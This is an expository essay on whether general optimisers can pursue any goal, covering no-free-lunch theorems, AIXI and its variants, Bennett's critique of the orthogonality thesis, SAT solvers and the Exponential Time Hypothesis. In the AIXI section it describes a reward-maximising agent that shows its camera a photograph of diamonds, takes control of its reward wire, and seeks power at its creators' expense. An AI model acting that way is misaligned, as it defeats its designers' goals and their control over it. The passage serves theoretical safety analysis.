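Σ_f P(f) × (performance of the method on f),

which is high when the method does well on the functions that are likely to come up. But merely knowing that some functions are likelier than others is no reason to choose one method over another, because the methods tie again in an average over all possible distributions P. A designer needs to know what the structure is and build it into the method.

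Wolpert uses cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods, to illustrate the difficulty. A researcher holds back some of the data, sees which method predicts it best, and uses that method. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts worst, yet averaged over all possible functions, it does as well as cross-validation. Almost everyone would still choose cross-validation. That choice commits them to some belief about which functions are likely, though nobody has managed to write that belief down.

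Past experience alone cannot supply the missing justification. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine a population of creatures, each with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day the creatures are given one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the population began with equal numbers of every possible function, only one survivor in 19 passes a test on a new number, the same rate as chance. Evolution can strengthen a useful bias only if the first generation already has one.

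The uniform average is not a neutral starting point. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who objects that people who adopt a uniform prior are "a priori certain that the world is irregular". This certainty rules out learning from experience from the start. The paper also notes that critics who choose another prior must justify it too, and that one might instead ask why anyone should postulate a prior at all.

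### A prior that favours simple functions

The best-developed alternative gives more weight to functions that a short program can compute. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give each function the weight

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f's scores when given X and Y, and c makes the weights add up to 1. Each extra bit halves the weight. Typing a program at random, bit by bit, would produce functions in roughly these proportions. The ideal agent AIXI uses a similar prior over whole environments.

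Under this prior, some methods beat others. One function might score 1 only at the first candidate, and another only at some arbitrary candidate among a million. A program for the first is equally short however many candidates there are, while a program for the second usually has to include about 20 bits to specify where the 1 is. The functions are shuffled versions of each other, but the prior gives them different weights, so the condition for the theorem fails once the search space is large enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that the methods then differ even in the expected number of queries needed to find a maximum, which is the measure that matters most in practice.

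The gain is limited, though. For every method that a computer could run, there is a constant c_a greater than zero such that

expected number of queries ≥ c_a × |X|.

The proof uses a short procedure that simulates a given search method on every possible function and outputs the one on which the method does worst. This procedure and the method's code together form a short program for that function, so the function's weight does not shrink towards zero as the search space grows. The method finds this function's maximum only at its last query.

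A second proof covers even methods that no computer could run. It relies on needle-in-a-haystack functions, which score 1 at one candidate and 0 everywhere else, so a miss gives no clue to which remaining candidate is the needle. Each of these |X| functions has a weight of at least a constant divided by |X|, so together they hold at least a fixed share of the total weight, however large the space. Even the best method needs (|X| + 1)/2 queries on average to find the needle.

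These bounds rule out less than they seem to. Everitt and colleagues note that if a method's description is 100 bits long, c_a is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For the 10²⁰ combinations of the safe, the first bound is then less than one query, so it excludes nothing. For a design with 300 yes-or-no choices, the bound is about 2²⁰⁰ queries, but nearly all of that average could come from a function with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A method could therefore have that average and still find the maximum quickly in every case anyone will ever meet.

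The needle functions are a more serious difficulty, because a goal as simple to state as "open the safe" can be one of them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that simplicity does not adequately measure how hard a function is to optimise, although a simplicity prior is, in a certain sense, optimal for prediction. This difference between prediction and search also weakens Armstrong's oracle argument.

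Later work has mostly been about prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a bias towards short programs, which may draw on all the information the learner already has, is the only known answer to the problem of where a learner's bias comes from. The ideal version is not computable, but they cite several studies, including one from 2024 by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, that attribute the success of practical neural networks to a preference for simplicity. One possible cause is that a disproportionate share of a large network's possible settings compute functions that a much smaller network could also compute. Even a random choice among settings that fit the data would then tend to pick a simple function. Nobody yet knows whether this preference extends to every kind of short program.

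Wolpert would not say that any of this gets around the theorem, since a preference for short programs is one more assumption about which functions are likely. He is right, but someone building an optimiser only needs that assumption to be true of the goals and the world in question. The success of ordinary prediction and engineering is good evidence that it often is, at least for anyone who already accepts that the past is some guide to the future.

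### What the theorem excludes

The theorem rules out two things that "general optimiser" could mean. The first is a black-box method that is at least as good as every other on all functions and better on some. Such a method would have a higher average than the others, but all the averages are equal. The second is a method that beats random choice on average over any set of equally likely functions that is closed under permutation.

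The theorem does not limit which objectives a method can accept. Hill climbing accepts any function on a space whose candidates have neighbours, and does well on some and badly on others. The theorem also does not rule out a single method that does well on all the objectives people can state and have reason to care about, because those are a tiny fraction of the functions it averages over. It does not apply to methods that can read the objective, as Dijkstra's algorithm reads a road map, though these may still face problems that take impossibly long to solve.

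The theorem hardly affects the orthogonality thesis itself. For any function, there is a method that queries the best candidate first, so the theorem cannot show that some goal is impossible to pursue capably. Finding that method, however, may be as hard as solving the problem. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis compares an agent that wants a high score with one that is paid to get it. Both agents face the same function, so a comparison of averages across different functions is not relevant to the strong form.

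## AIXI: an ideal agent that maximises any reward

A preference for simple functions gives only a limited advantage to a search method that can only score candidates one at a time. AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, applies a similar preference to possible worlds and plans its actions in all of them with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build it, but its definition allows any reward, so some defenders of the orthogonality thesis have treated it as proof that the highest intelligence is compatible with any goal.

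### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in rounds. In round t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. It doesn't know in advance how its actions will affect its percepts.

To predict this, AIXI uses a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every program that could be generating its percepts. Each program p runs on a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. The program reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and its weight is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the combined weight of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, as

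ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

The sum runs over all programs whose output begins with e₁…eₘ given the input a₁…aₘ. This excludes any program whose output so far differs from what AIXI has observed. Among the remaining programs, a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

AIXI then works out the expected total reward of every course of action up to a last round m. A course of action can branch, because the best move in a later round depends on what happens before it. AIXI takes the first action of the best course, receives a percept, and repeats the whole calculation. The formula is

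aₜ = argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Here "argmax" picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. Each Σ sums over the percepts that could come next, and each "max" takes the best action in response. The bracket is the total reward along one possible future, and ξ is the weight of that future. In versions without a last round, later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.

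The formula has no separate rule for exploration. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to add more reward later than it loses by trying. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the prior, though others may do better in a particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would outperform AIXI on Earth, and that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

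### Two worlds and two rewards

Suppose AIXI has one round left and can press one of two buttons. Only two programs fit everything it has seen. Program A is 10 bits long and program B is 12, so A has four times the weight of B, or 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

| Button | If program A is right (80%) | If program B is right (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 paperclips, 0 staples | 0 paperclips, 20 staples |
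| Right | 6 paperclips, 6 staples | 6 paperclips, 6 staples |

If AIXI earns one point per paperclip, the left button is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average and the right button 6, so it presses left. If it earns one point per staple, the left button is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right button still 6, so it presses right. AIXI makes the same forecasts of paperclips and staples in both cases.

The example assumes that AIXI can already predict what earns points. In general it has to learn this, because rewards arrive as part of its percepts and each program has to predict them along with the rest. An operator can therefore give a running AIXI a new goal by rewarding different things. But AIXI would treat the change as a newly discovered fact about its environment, and might need to see several rewards before it changed its behaviour.

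### Armstrong's proof of principle

In a 2012 draft, Armstrong describes AIXI as the best possible agent in theory and says such methods work for "whatever utility function is plugged into them". Armstrong concludes that the orthogonality thesis seems trivially true at this level of abstraction. Arbital uses similar formulas, for agents larger than their environments, as counterexamples to any claim that all possible minds must share some aim. It adds that there is no known reason why agents that maximise worthwhile happiness would have practical counterparts but paperclip maximisers would not.

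In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano thought that these unbounded agents provided the only robust argument for the thesis. He noted that they leave open whether an efficient agent could have any goal.

Armstrong tries to bridge this gap with a thought experiment. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with all its resources and a goal G, whose task is to design an AI that could run in the physical world and would achieve G. The super-agent would find the most effective design. If it succeeded, an efficient agent with goal G would be possible, whether or not the super-agent could ever exist.

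The argument is weak because it depends on an efficient agent with goal G being possible. For some goals, even the best possible design might be poor, and the super-agent would discover that. Armstrong argues that such a failure would be extraordinary, since it would mean that a society with a million years and vast resources could not design an efficient agent with that goal. That may be a good reason to doubt that any goal rules out an efficient agent, but that reason does not depend on AIXI.

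### Why AIXI cannot simply be told to make diamonds

Armstrong's phrase about plugging in a utility function also needs correcting, because Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, can only optimise direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. He adds that it would not be easy to alter the design to pursue a goal in the outside world, such as creating huge diamonds. He does not regard this as a counterexample to the thesis, which requires only that some possible agent has each goal, not that every design can accept it.

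If an engineer tried to get around the limit by connecting a camera to a program that counts diamonds, and giving AIXI one point of reward for each, AIXI would maximise the count it receives as input. Making diamonds is one way to raise the count, but holding a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera is easier, and taking control of the wire that carries the reward is more reliable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite an argument that AIXI would seek power whatever form of reward its creators chose, even at their expense.

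It is also hard to bypass the camera and count the diamonds in AIXI's own model of the world, because AIXI has an infinite collection of programs instead of a single model, and none of the programs labels anything as a diamond. One program might track individual atoms, while another computes quantum fields in which atoms appear only as patterns. Two programs could even output the same percepts although one simulates a vault full of diamonds and the other an empty vault. A rule for scoring diamonds would have to recognise them inside every program that might be right.

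Daniel Dewey addressed the first difficulty in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His agents have no reward channel. They assign utility to whole interaction histories, which include everything the agent has done and perceived. If the designers can't write down the right utility function, the agent can consider several candidates, give each a probability based on its history, and maximise the weighted average. A history in which the agent covers the camera with a photograph can then score badly, even if the final image looks excellent. But someone still has to specify the candidates and what would count as evidence for each.

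Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) addresses the second difficulty. An ontology here is the set of things and states in a model of the world. A goal that refers to things in an agent's old model may become meaningless when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc's method looks for a translation between the two models under which actions have matching effects. For example, suppose an old model of a house has three rooms in a row, and a new model divides each room into two cells. If movement between the cells corresponds to movement between the rooms, the agent can give each cell the value of its room.

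The method works on models with a finite number of states, and it is less helpful when nothing in the new model behaves like the thing the agent valued. A commenter on the Arbital page gave the example of phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists thought burning released. An agent built to maximise phlogiston would have nothing to maximise once it learned modern chemistry. The commenter suspected that paperclips have a milder version of this problem, because an agent that discovered static electricity might decide that any two sheets clinging together contained a paperclip. A translation could match the old concept in every case its designers had considered and still be wrong in a new case like this.

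Christiano suggested on the same page that the limit to sensory goals might not be unique to AIXI. Optimising sensory signals could be a core part of some useful algorithms, and redirecting those algorithms towards goals about the outside world might take a constant share of an agent's resources. Agents with such goals would then be possible but always somewhat less efficient, contrary to the strong form of the thesis. He offered this as one of several possibilities and gave no evidence for it.

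### A wider class of utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter made the idea of utility over histories rigorous. Their version of AIXI accepts any continuous utility function u that gives each history a score of zero or more, so the environment no longer has to supply rewards. The agent keeps the same mixture of programs and chooses the policy with the highest expected u.

Continuity means, roughly, that events in the very distant future hardly affect the score. Without it, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and taking it in round t earns 1 − 1/t. Acting in round 10 earns 0.9 and acting in round 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more round, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

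Their theory also has to deal with programs that stop printing. No algorithm can filter out all such programs in advance, so AIXI's mixture includes them. When a program stops, this can be interpreted as the agent dying, or as the program running out of predictions, which leaves the agent ignorant of what follows. Wyeth and Hutter show how an agent can handle this ignorance by assuming the worst continuation.

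The choice can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, a safe action earns 1 point, while a risky one earns 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the points arrive. The first round's points count for half, the next round's for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If ending means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is 1 point per round, since the environment never gives less, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3. The agent therefore prefers a different action in each case, even though its beliefs and the rewards are the same. A goal for this kind of agent has to cover histories that break off as well as those that continue.

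Wyeth and Hutter's utilities are still functions of the agent's actions and percepts, so the diamond problem remains in a different form. A designer could define u as the number of diamonds that probably exist, given the agent's history. Tampering with the camera would not raise that number, because the history would record the tampering. If this function were continuous, the theory would guarantee an optimal policy for it. But to calculate the number, the designer would still need the missing rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. The theory can handle many goals about the outside world, provided somebody can write them as functions of a history.

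### What AIXI costs

AIXI is incomputable, so no program can calculate its choices exactly, however long it runs. A computer could approximate ξ from below by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one that prints the right percepts. The total would only go up, but there would be no way to tell how much was still missing, because a program that has printed nothing so far might still print the right percepts later. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the value of the best policy in their general version of AIXI can also be approximated from below, if the utility function meets certain conditions and the agent assumes the worst when predictions run out.

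Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, which limits programs to l bits and t computing steps per round. It first searches for proofs that programs never overestimate the reward they will earn, and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof. In each round it runs all of these programs, each of which produces an action and an estimate of future reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The proofs prevent AIXItl from choosing a bad program's action because of an inflated estimate.

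There are about 2^l programs to run, so each action takes about t × 2^l steps, on top of the initial search for proofs. With t at a million and l at only 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed letters, that is about 10³⁶ steps. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need some 40 billion years for one action, nearly three times the age of the universe. A longer limit makes this much worse, since each extra bit doubles the time. (Levin search, another method that runs all short programs, has a similar exponential cost.)

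AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI. Armstrong describes its efficiency as comparable to AIXI's, but that is true only of the quality of its decisions. Because AIXItl is an actual algorithm, it strengthens the case that an agent can exist mathematically for any reward. It doesn't strengthen the case that such an agent is physically possible. It needs an infeasible amount of computation whatever its goal, so it provides no evidence about which goals a practical agent could have.

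Practical versions of AIXI must leave out most of the programs it considers. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) cites work by Joel Veness and colleagues as an example of research on such approximations. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), they replaced the set of all programs with a set of decision trees that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. A data compression technique lets a computer average over an enormous number of these trees with little computation. Their agent chooses actions by sampling possible futures instead of examining all of them.

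Veness and colleagues tested this agent on several small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker, without telling it the rules. With enough experience and search, it played optimally or nearly optimally on the smaller ones. In tic-tac-toe, it had 9 possible moves and 19,683 possible observations, one for each way of filling nine squares with a nought, a cross or a blank. The hardest problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent received only 16 bits of information at a time, such as whether a wall was next to it or a ghost was in view. It learned to avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts for points after eating a power pill.

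One design therefore learned several games from their rewards alone, which makes it a modest general optimiser. It had to learn each game separately, and the games were tiny compared with even a simple real task. Unlike AIXI, the approximation also can't represent a prediction that depends on something that happened long before the few bits a tree can consult.

An ideal agent may not need a world model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, which uses its history to predict the total reward that will follow each action, without simulating the environment or planning ahead. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but acts at random in a small fixed share of rounds. Kim and Lee prove that its performance eventually comes as close to optimal as its designers like, provided its set of predictors includes one that is correct for its own behaviour.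 They also tested a computable approximation.

The full AIQI is no more practical than AIXI, but it shows that near-optimal behaviour does not require a separate planner and world model. It is also harder to redirect, because it forecasts total reward under its current goal, and those forecasts stop being useful when the goal changes. Forecasts of paperclips and staples would remain useful if the goal changed from one to the other. Such an agent could be given any reward from the start (orthogonality in design), but it would have to relearn its predictions to take on a new one.

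### A bad reference machine

The weights in AIXI's mixture depend on the machine U, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed-length translation program, so changing machines adds at most a constant to the number of errors. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no similar guarantee, though many researchers had hoped for one.

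An agent differs from a predictor because its own actions determine what evidence it sees. Leike and Hutter exploit this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy π, such as always staying in one room, and construct an environment ν that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays a reward of zero forever. They then choose a machine whose mixture is

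ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ξ is an ordinary mixture and ε is a small number. (The weights need not add up to 1.)

While the agent obeys π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can count against ν. Its share of the agent's belief stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent if ε is 0.01. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, disobedience is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), here slightly less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow π for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Because it never disobeys, it never learns that the threat is empty.

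A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even at simple tasks. If AIXI earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can tie it to a policy that is right only a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter prove that some choices of universal Turing machine bring AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a standard measure of machine intelligence. With other choices, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the highest possible. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent does better in some environment without doing worse in another, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property.

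The obvious remedy is to require a natural machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Requiring that the machine can easily simulate an ordinary one doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only 7 extra bits to do so when ε is 0.01. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, as AIQI does with its random actions. Such an agent would eventually test the threat, but if the threat were real, the test would ruin the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, while acknowledging that a bad prior can stop it from ever acting optimally.

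### Bennett's argument against the orthogonality thesis

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett draws a much larger conclusion from these results. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he compares AI theorists to Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that theorists similarly imagine an intelligent program acting on the world through a machine, and forget that the program does nothing until the machine interprets it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (2025) applies this to goals. Bennett argues that intelligence depends on embodiment, because AIXI can perform well or badly depending on its machine, and that every body favours some goals over others. He concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent, and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore false.

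Bennett sets out the proof in his thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025). Let f₁ be a program, f₂ a body that turns the program into behaviour, and f₃ an environment that returns 1 if the behaviour satisfies the goals pursued there and 0 otherwise. Success means that f₃(f₂(f₁)) = 1. Success depends on the body, because for a given program and environment, one body makes the program fail while another is wired to succeed whatever the program is. A fixed program in a fixed body produces one behaviour, which satisfies some goals and not others. Bennett infers that goals depend on the body too.

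The two-button example can test whether dependence on the machine implies dependence on the goal. Suppose that program A describes the true world. With the original machine, the paperclip agent presses left and makes 10 paperclips, and the staple agent presses right and makes 6 staples, so both choose the best button. On a different machine, A is 12 bits long and B is 10, so B has 80 per cent of the weight. The paperclip agent now values the left button at 2 and the right at 6, so it presses right and makes 6 paperclips instead of 10. The staple agent values the left button at 16 and the right at 6, so it presses left and makes no staples. Both agents do worse with the new machine, but each still has its goal.

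Goals can also vary while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter mention that replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that maximises reward into one that minimises it. Both agents use the same machine and the same mixture of programs. Wyeth and Hutter's result is broader: for every continuous utility function, it guarantees a policy that is optimal by the agent's own beliefs, whichever of the usual mixtures the agent starts from.

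Bennett is right that the same machine can hinder agents with some goals more than agents with others. A machine that produces a dogmatic prior could trap a reward-maximising agent for life, because the agent expects only zero rewards if it disobeys π. An agent that minimises reward would regard that future as ideal, so it would normally disobey π at once. If the next reward were not zero, it would learn that the prediction was false and, after this short delay, carry on with the ordinary mixture ξ.

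But this does not refute the thesis as Bostrom stated it, which is only about which pairings of intelligence and goal are possible, and each pairing may have a different body. Bennett refutes the claim that knowing an agent's body and abilities would reveal nothing about its goals. To refute Bostrom, he would need to show that there is some goal no capable agent could have in any body. His premises suggest the opposite, since the first step of the proof provides a successful body for each environment and its goals. However, a body wired to succeed is not very intelligent, so this does not prove Bostrom's thesis either.

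The second step of the proof also fails to distinguish satisfying a goal from having one. It holds the behaviour fixed and varies the goal that the behaviour is judged against. But an agent chooses its behaviour to suit its goal, so a new goal usually leads to new behaviour, as with the two buttons. A person who makes only paperclips won't satisfy a customer who wants staples, but this doesn't show that they would be any less clever at making staples.

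Yudkowsky's strong form is also consistent with the argument. If an agent that wants paperclips and one that makes them for pay run on the same machine, a bad prior about how to make paperclips hinders both equally. Bennett's point is a stronger objection to the idea that one efficient system could accept every goal, because its builders would have to choose a single machine, and any machine they chose might suit some goals much better than others.

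## Satisfiability solvers and universal search: any goal whose solutions can be checked

A SAT solver takes a list of true-or-false conditions and looks for a way to satisfy them all at once. Unlike AIXItl, SAT solvers run on an ordinary laptop, and engineers use them to check chip designs and draw up timetables. A solver has no built-in facts about the world, so somebody has to write both the facts and the goal as conditions, but a huge variety of goals can be written this way.

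### One solver and two goals

Suppose that a mechanic has one working day and three vehicles to repair. The car takes half a day. The van also takes half a day, but a part for it only arrives at noon. The bus takes the whole day. Four variables, each true or false, describe the possible schedules:

- M: the mechanic repairs the car in the morning.
- A: the mechanic repairs the car in the afternoon.
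- V: the mechanic repairs the van in the afternoon.
- B: the mechanic repairs the bus.

Five conditions, called clauses, prevent clashes:

- not M or not A
- not A or not V
- not B or not M
- not B or not A
- not B or not V

A clause is true if at least one of its parts is true. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. In this example, six of the 16 possible assignments do, including the one in which the mechanic does nothing.

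Extra clauses express the goal. If the mechanic wants to repair as many vehicles as possible, the solver can first look for a schedule with at least one repair, then two, then three. For at least two of the four variables to be true, every group of three must contain a true one, which takes four clauses: "M or A or V", "M or A or B", "M or V or B" and "A or V or B". The solver finds such a schedule, with the car in the morning and the van in the afternoon. For at least three to be true, every pair must contain a true one, which takes six clauses. No schedule satisfies them, so two repairs is the maximum.

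Now suppose the mechanic wants to earn as much as possible, and charges 200 euros for the car, 250 for the van and 600 for the bus. The five original clauses stay the same, and new clauses add up the fees one binary digit at a time, as a calculator's circuits do, and compare the total with a threshold. The solver finds a schedule that earns at least 600 euros, by repairing the bus, and none that earns at least 601.

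The total must lie between 0 and 1,050 euros, so 11 runs are enough if each one halves the remaining range, whereas raising the threshold one euro at a time would take hundreds. With halving, a range of a million euros would need 20 runs.

### Why one problem can stand for so many

Scheduling is one use of a much more general method. When a computer checks a proposed solution, each step changes a few bits according to a fixed rule. We can give every bit at every moment its own variable, and write short clauses that require each step to follow the rule and the check to succeed. Any assignment that satisfies these clauses contains a solution and a complete record of the successful check. The number of clauses grows only moderately with the length of the check.

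P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Stephen Cook published this result in 1971, and Leonid Levin found it independently.

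In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. Fortnow notes that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have a fast method or none does. They include colouring a map with three colours and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities.

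Because of this equivalence, a program that always solved the travelling salesman problem quickly would, with the right translations, quickly solve every problem in NP. So in the worst case, the travelling salesman problem alone is as hard to solve quickly as the full range of problems given to a solver that accepts any goal whose solutions can be checked.

The translation only works if someone can write a program that recognises success. It works for the safe with 20 settings if the engineer knows how the lock is built. The solver can then use the details of the mechanism instead of trying combinations blindly. It also works for the hash function SHA-512, although the resulting clauses are so tangled that no solver can find an input with a chosen output. Nobody can write a program that recognises human flourishing. Some precisely defined goals also seem to lie outside NP. For example, a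 winning strategy in a large board game has to cover every reply the opponent could make, so there may be no short proof that it wins.

### How solvers learn from conflicts

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The solver guesses the value of one variable at a time and follows the consequences. If all but one part of a clause is false, the remaining part must be true. When a guess makes every part of a clause false, the solver works out which guesses were responsible, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to try something else.

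The search for three repairs shows how this saves work. Suppose the solver guesses that B is true. The clauses against clashes then make M and A false, which breaks "M or A", one of the six clauses for the goal. This conflict follows from B alone, so the solver adds the clause "not B". With B false, "M or B" and "A or B" make both M and A true, which breaks "not M or not A". There is no guess left to withdraw, so the conditions contradict each other, and the solver has ruled out all 16 assignments after a single guess.

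In larger problems, learned clauses save a great deal of work. A learned clause with ten variables excludes one in every 1,024 assignments, most of which the solver has never examined. Solvers regularly handle formulas from chip design with millions of variables. The usual explanation for this success is that most conditions in such a formula involve only a few neighbouring components, and that fixing a few key variables settles most of the others. But nobody can reliably predict from a formula how long a solver will take.

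Some small formulas are too hard for these solvers. Suppose that 21 repairs each take half a day and the mechanic has only 20 half-days. Anyone can see that this is impossible. The formula has only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a repair with a half-day, but an ordinary solver could run for longer than anyone would wait. The clauses it learns amount to a proof in resolution, a simple system of logic with no rules for counting. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof for this kind of problem grows exponentially with the number of half-days. Solvers with counting rules handle it easily, but other formulas are hard for them.

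### Universal search

In 1973 Levin also described a search method that needs only a program that checks solutions, not a set of clauses. It runs every possible program and checks what each one prints. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time.

The search can do this in phases. In phase i, it gives each program p of length |p| bits, up to i bits, a total of 2^(i−|p|) steps, including the time needed to check its output. As long as no program is the beginning of another, their shares add up to at most 1, so the phase takes at most 2^i steps. If some program p produces a solution and passes the check in t steps, the search succeeds by the first phase that gives p at least t steps. Adding up all the phases gives

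total steps ≤ 4 × 2^|p| × t.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. It gets 1,024 steps in phase 30, and the first 30 phases together take at most about 2³¹, or 2 billion, steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. If the program is 100 bits long and also needs 1,000 steps, the limit is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps, which would take a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second about 80 million years. Most useful programs are much longer than 100 bits, since a single line of 80 typed characters takes 640 bits.

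The factor 4 × 2^|p| does not depend on the size of the problem. If P equals NP, some program p finds solutions to SAT problems in polynomial time whenever they exist, so Levin's universal search already does too. But the factor would probably make it too slow to be useful.

Universal search is faster on goals with simple solutions. If all 20 settings of the safe are the same, a very short program prints the combination and the search soon opens the safe. An arbitrary combination takes about 66 bits to write down, so the search would take roughly as long as trying all 10²⁰ combinations. It also reuses nothing from one problem to help with the next.

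### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers usually measure the difficulty of SAT by its 3-SAT version, in which each clause has at most three parts. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, the best general method in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ assignments. The method goes through the variables in random order, gives each one the value the clauses force, and picks a value at random if they don't force one. Each improvement since 2005 had changed the base, 1.307, only in the fourth decimal place or later.

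The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant ε greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(εn) steps. If it is true, better algorithms could lower the base of 1.307, but only to some limit above 1. Researchers have used the hypothesis to derive hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems.

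The hypothesis is false. One of OpenAI's internal models found a disproof on 16 October 2026 and checked it the next day in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports. OpenAI announced it on 26 October, and Anthropic then published its own. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm even counts the satisfying assignments. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes

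2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps,

where O hides a constant. (OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound.) The exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, but does so extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be 97 per cent of n for a million variables, and still 66 per cent for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

The real constants are much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before that algorithm's proved bound beats those of the best earlier methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin's improved version starts to win at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Better tuning won't bring this down to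 a practical size, because Majdoddin calculates that no algorithm built on the same plan could win on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

An older and weaker hypothesis may still be true. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not that fast. Brunner and colleagues show that if this hypothesis is true, many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold with only slightly weaker bounds.

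*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) proves that the new speed-up extends well beyond 3-SAT, to any goal whose solutions a standard model of computer can guess and check in t steps. Without guessing, such a computer can find out in 2^O(t log log t / √log t) steps whether a solution exists.

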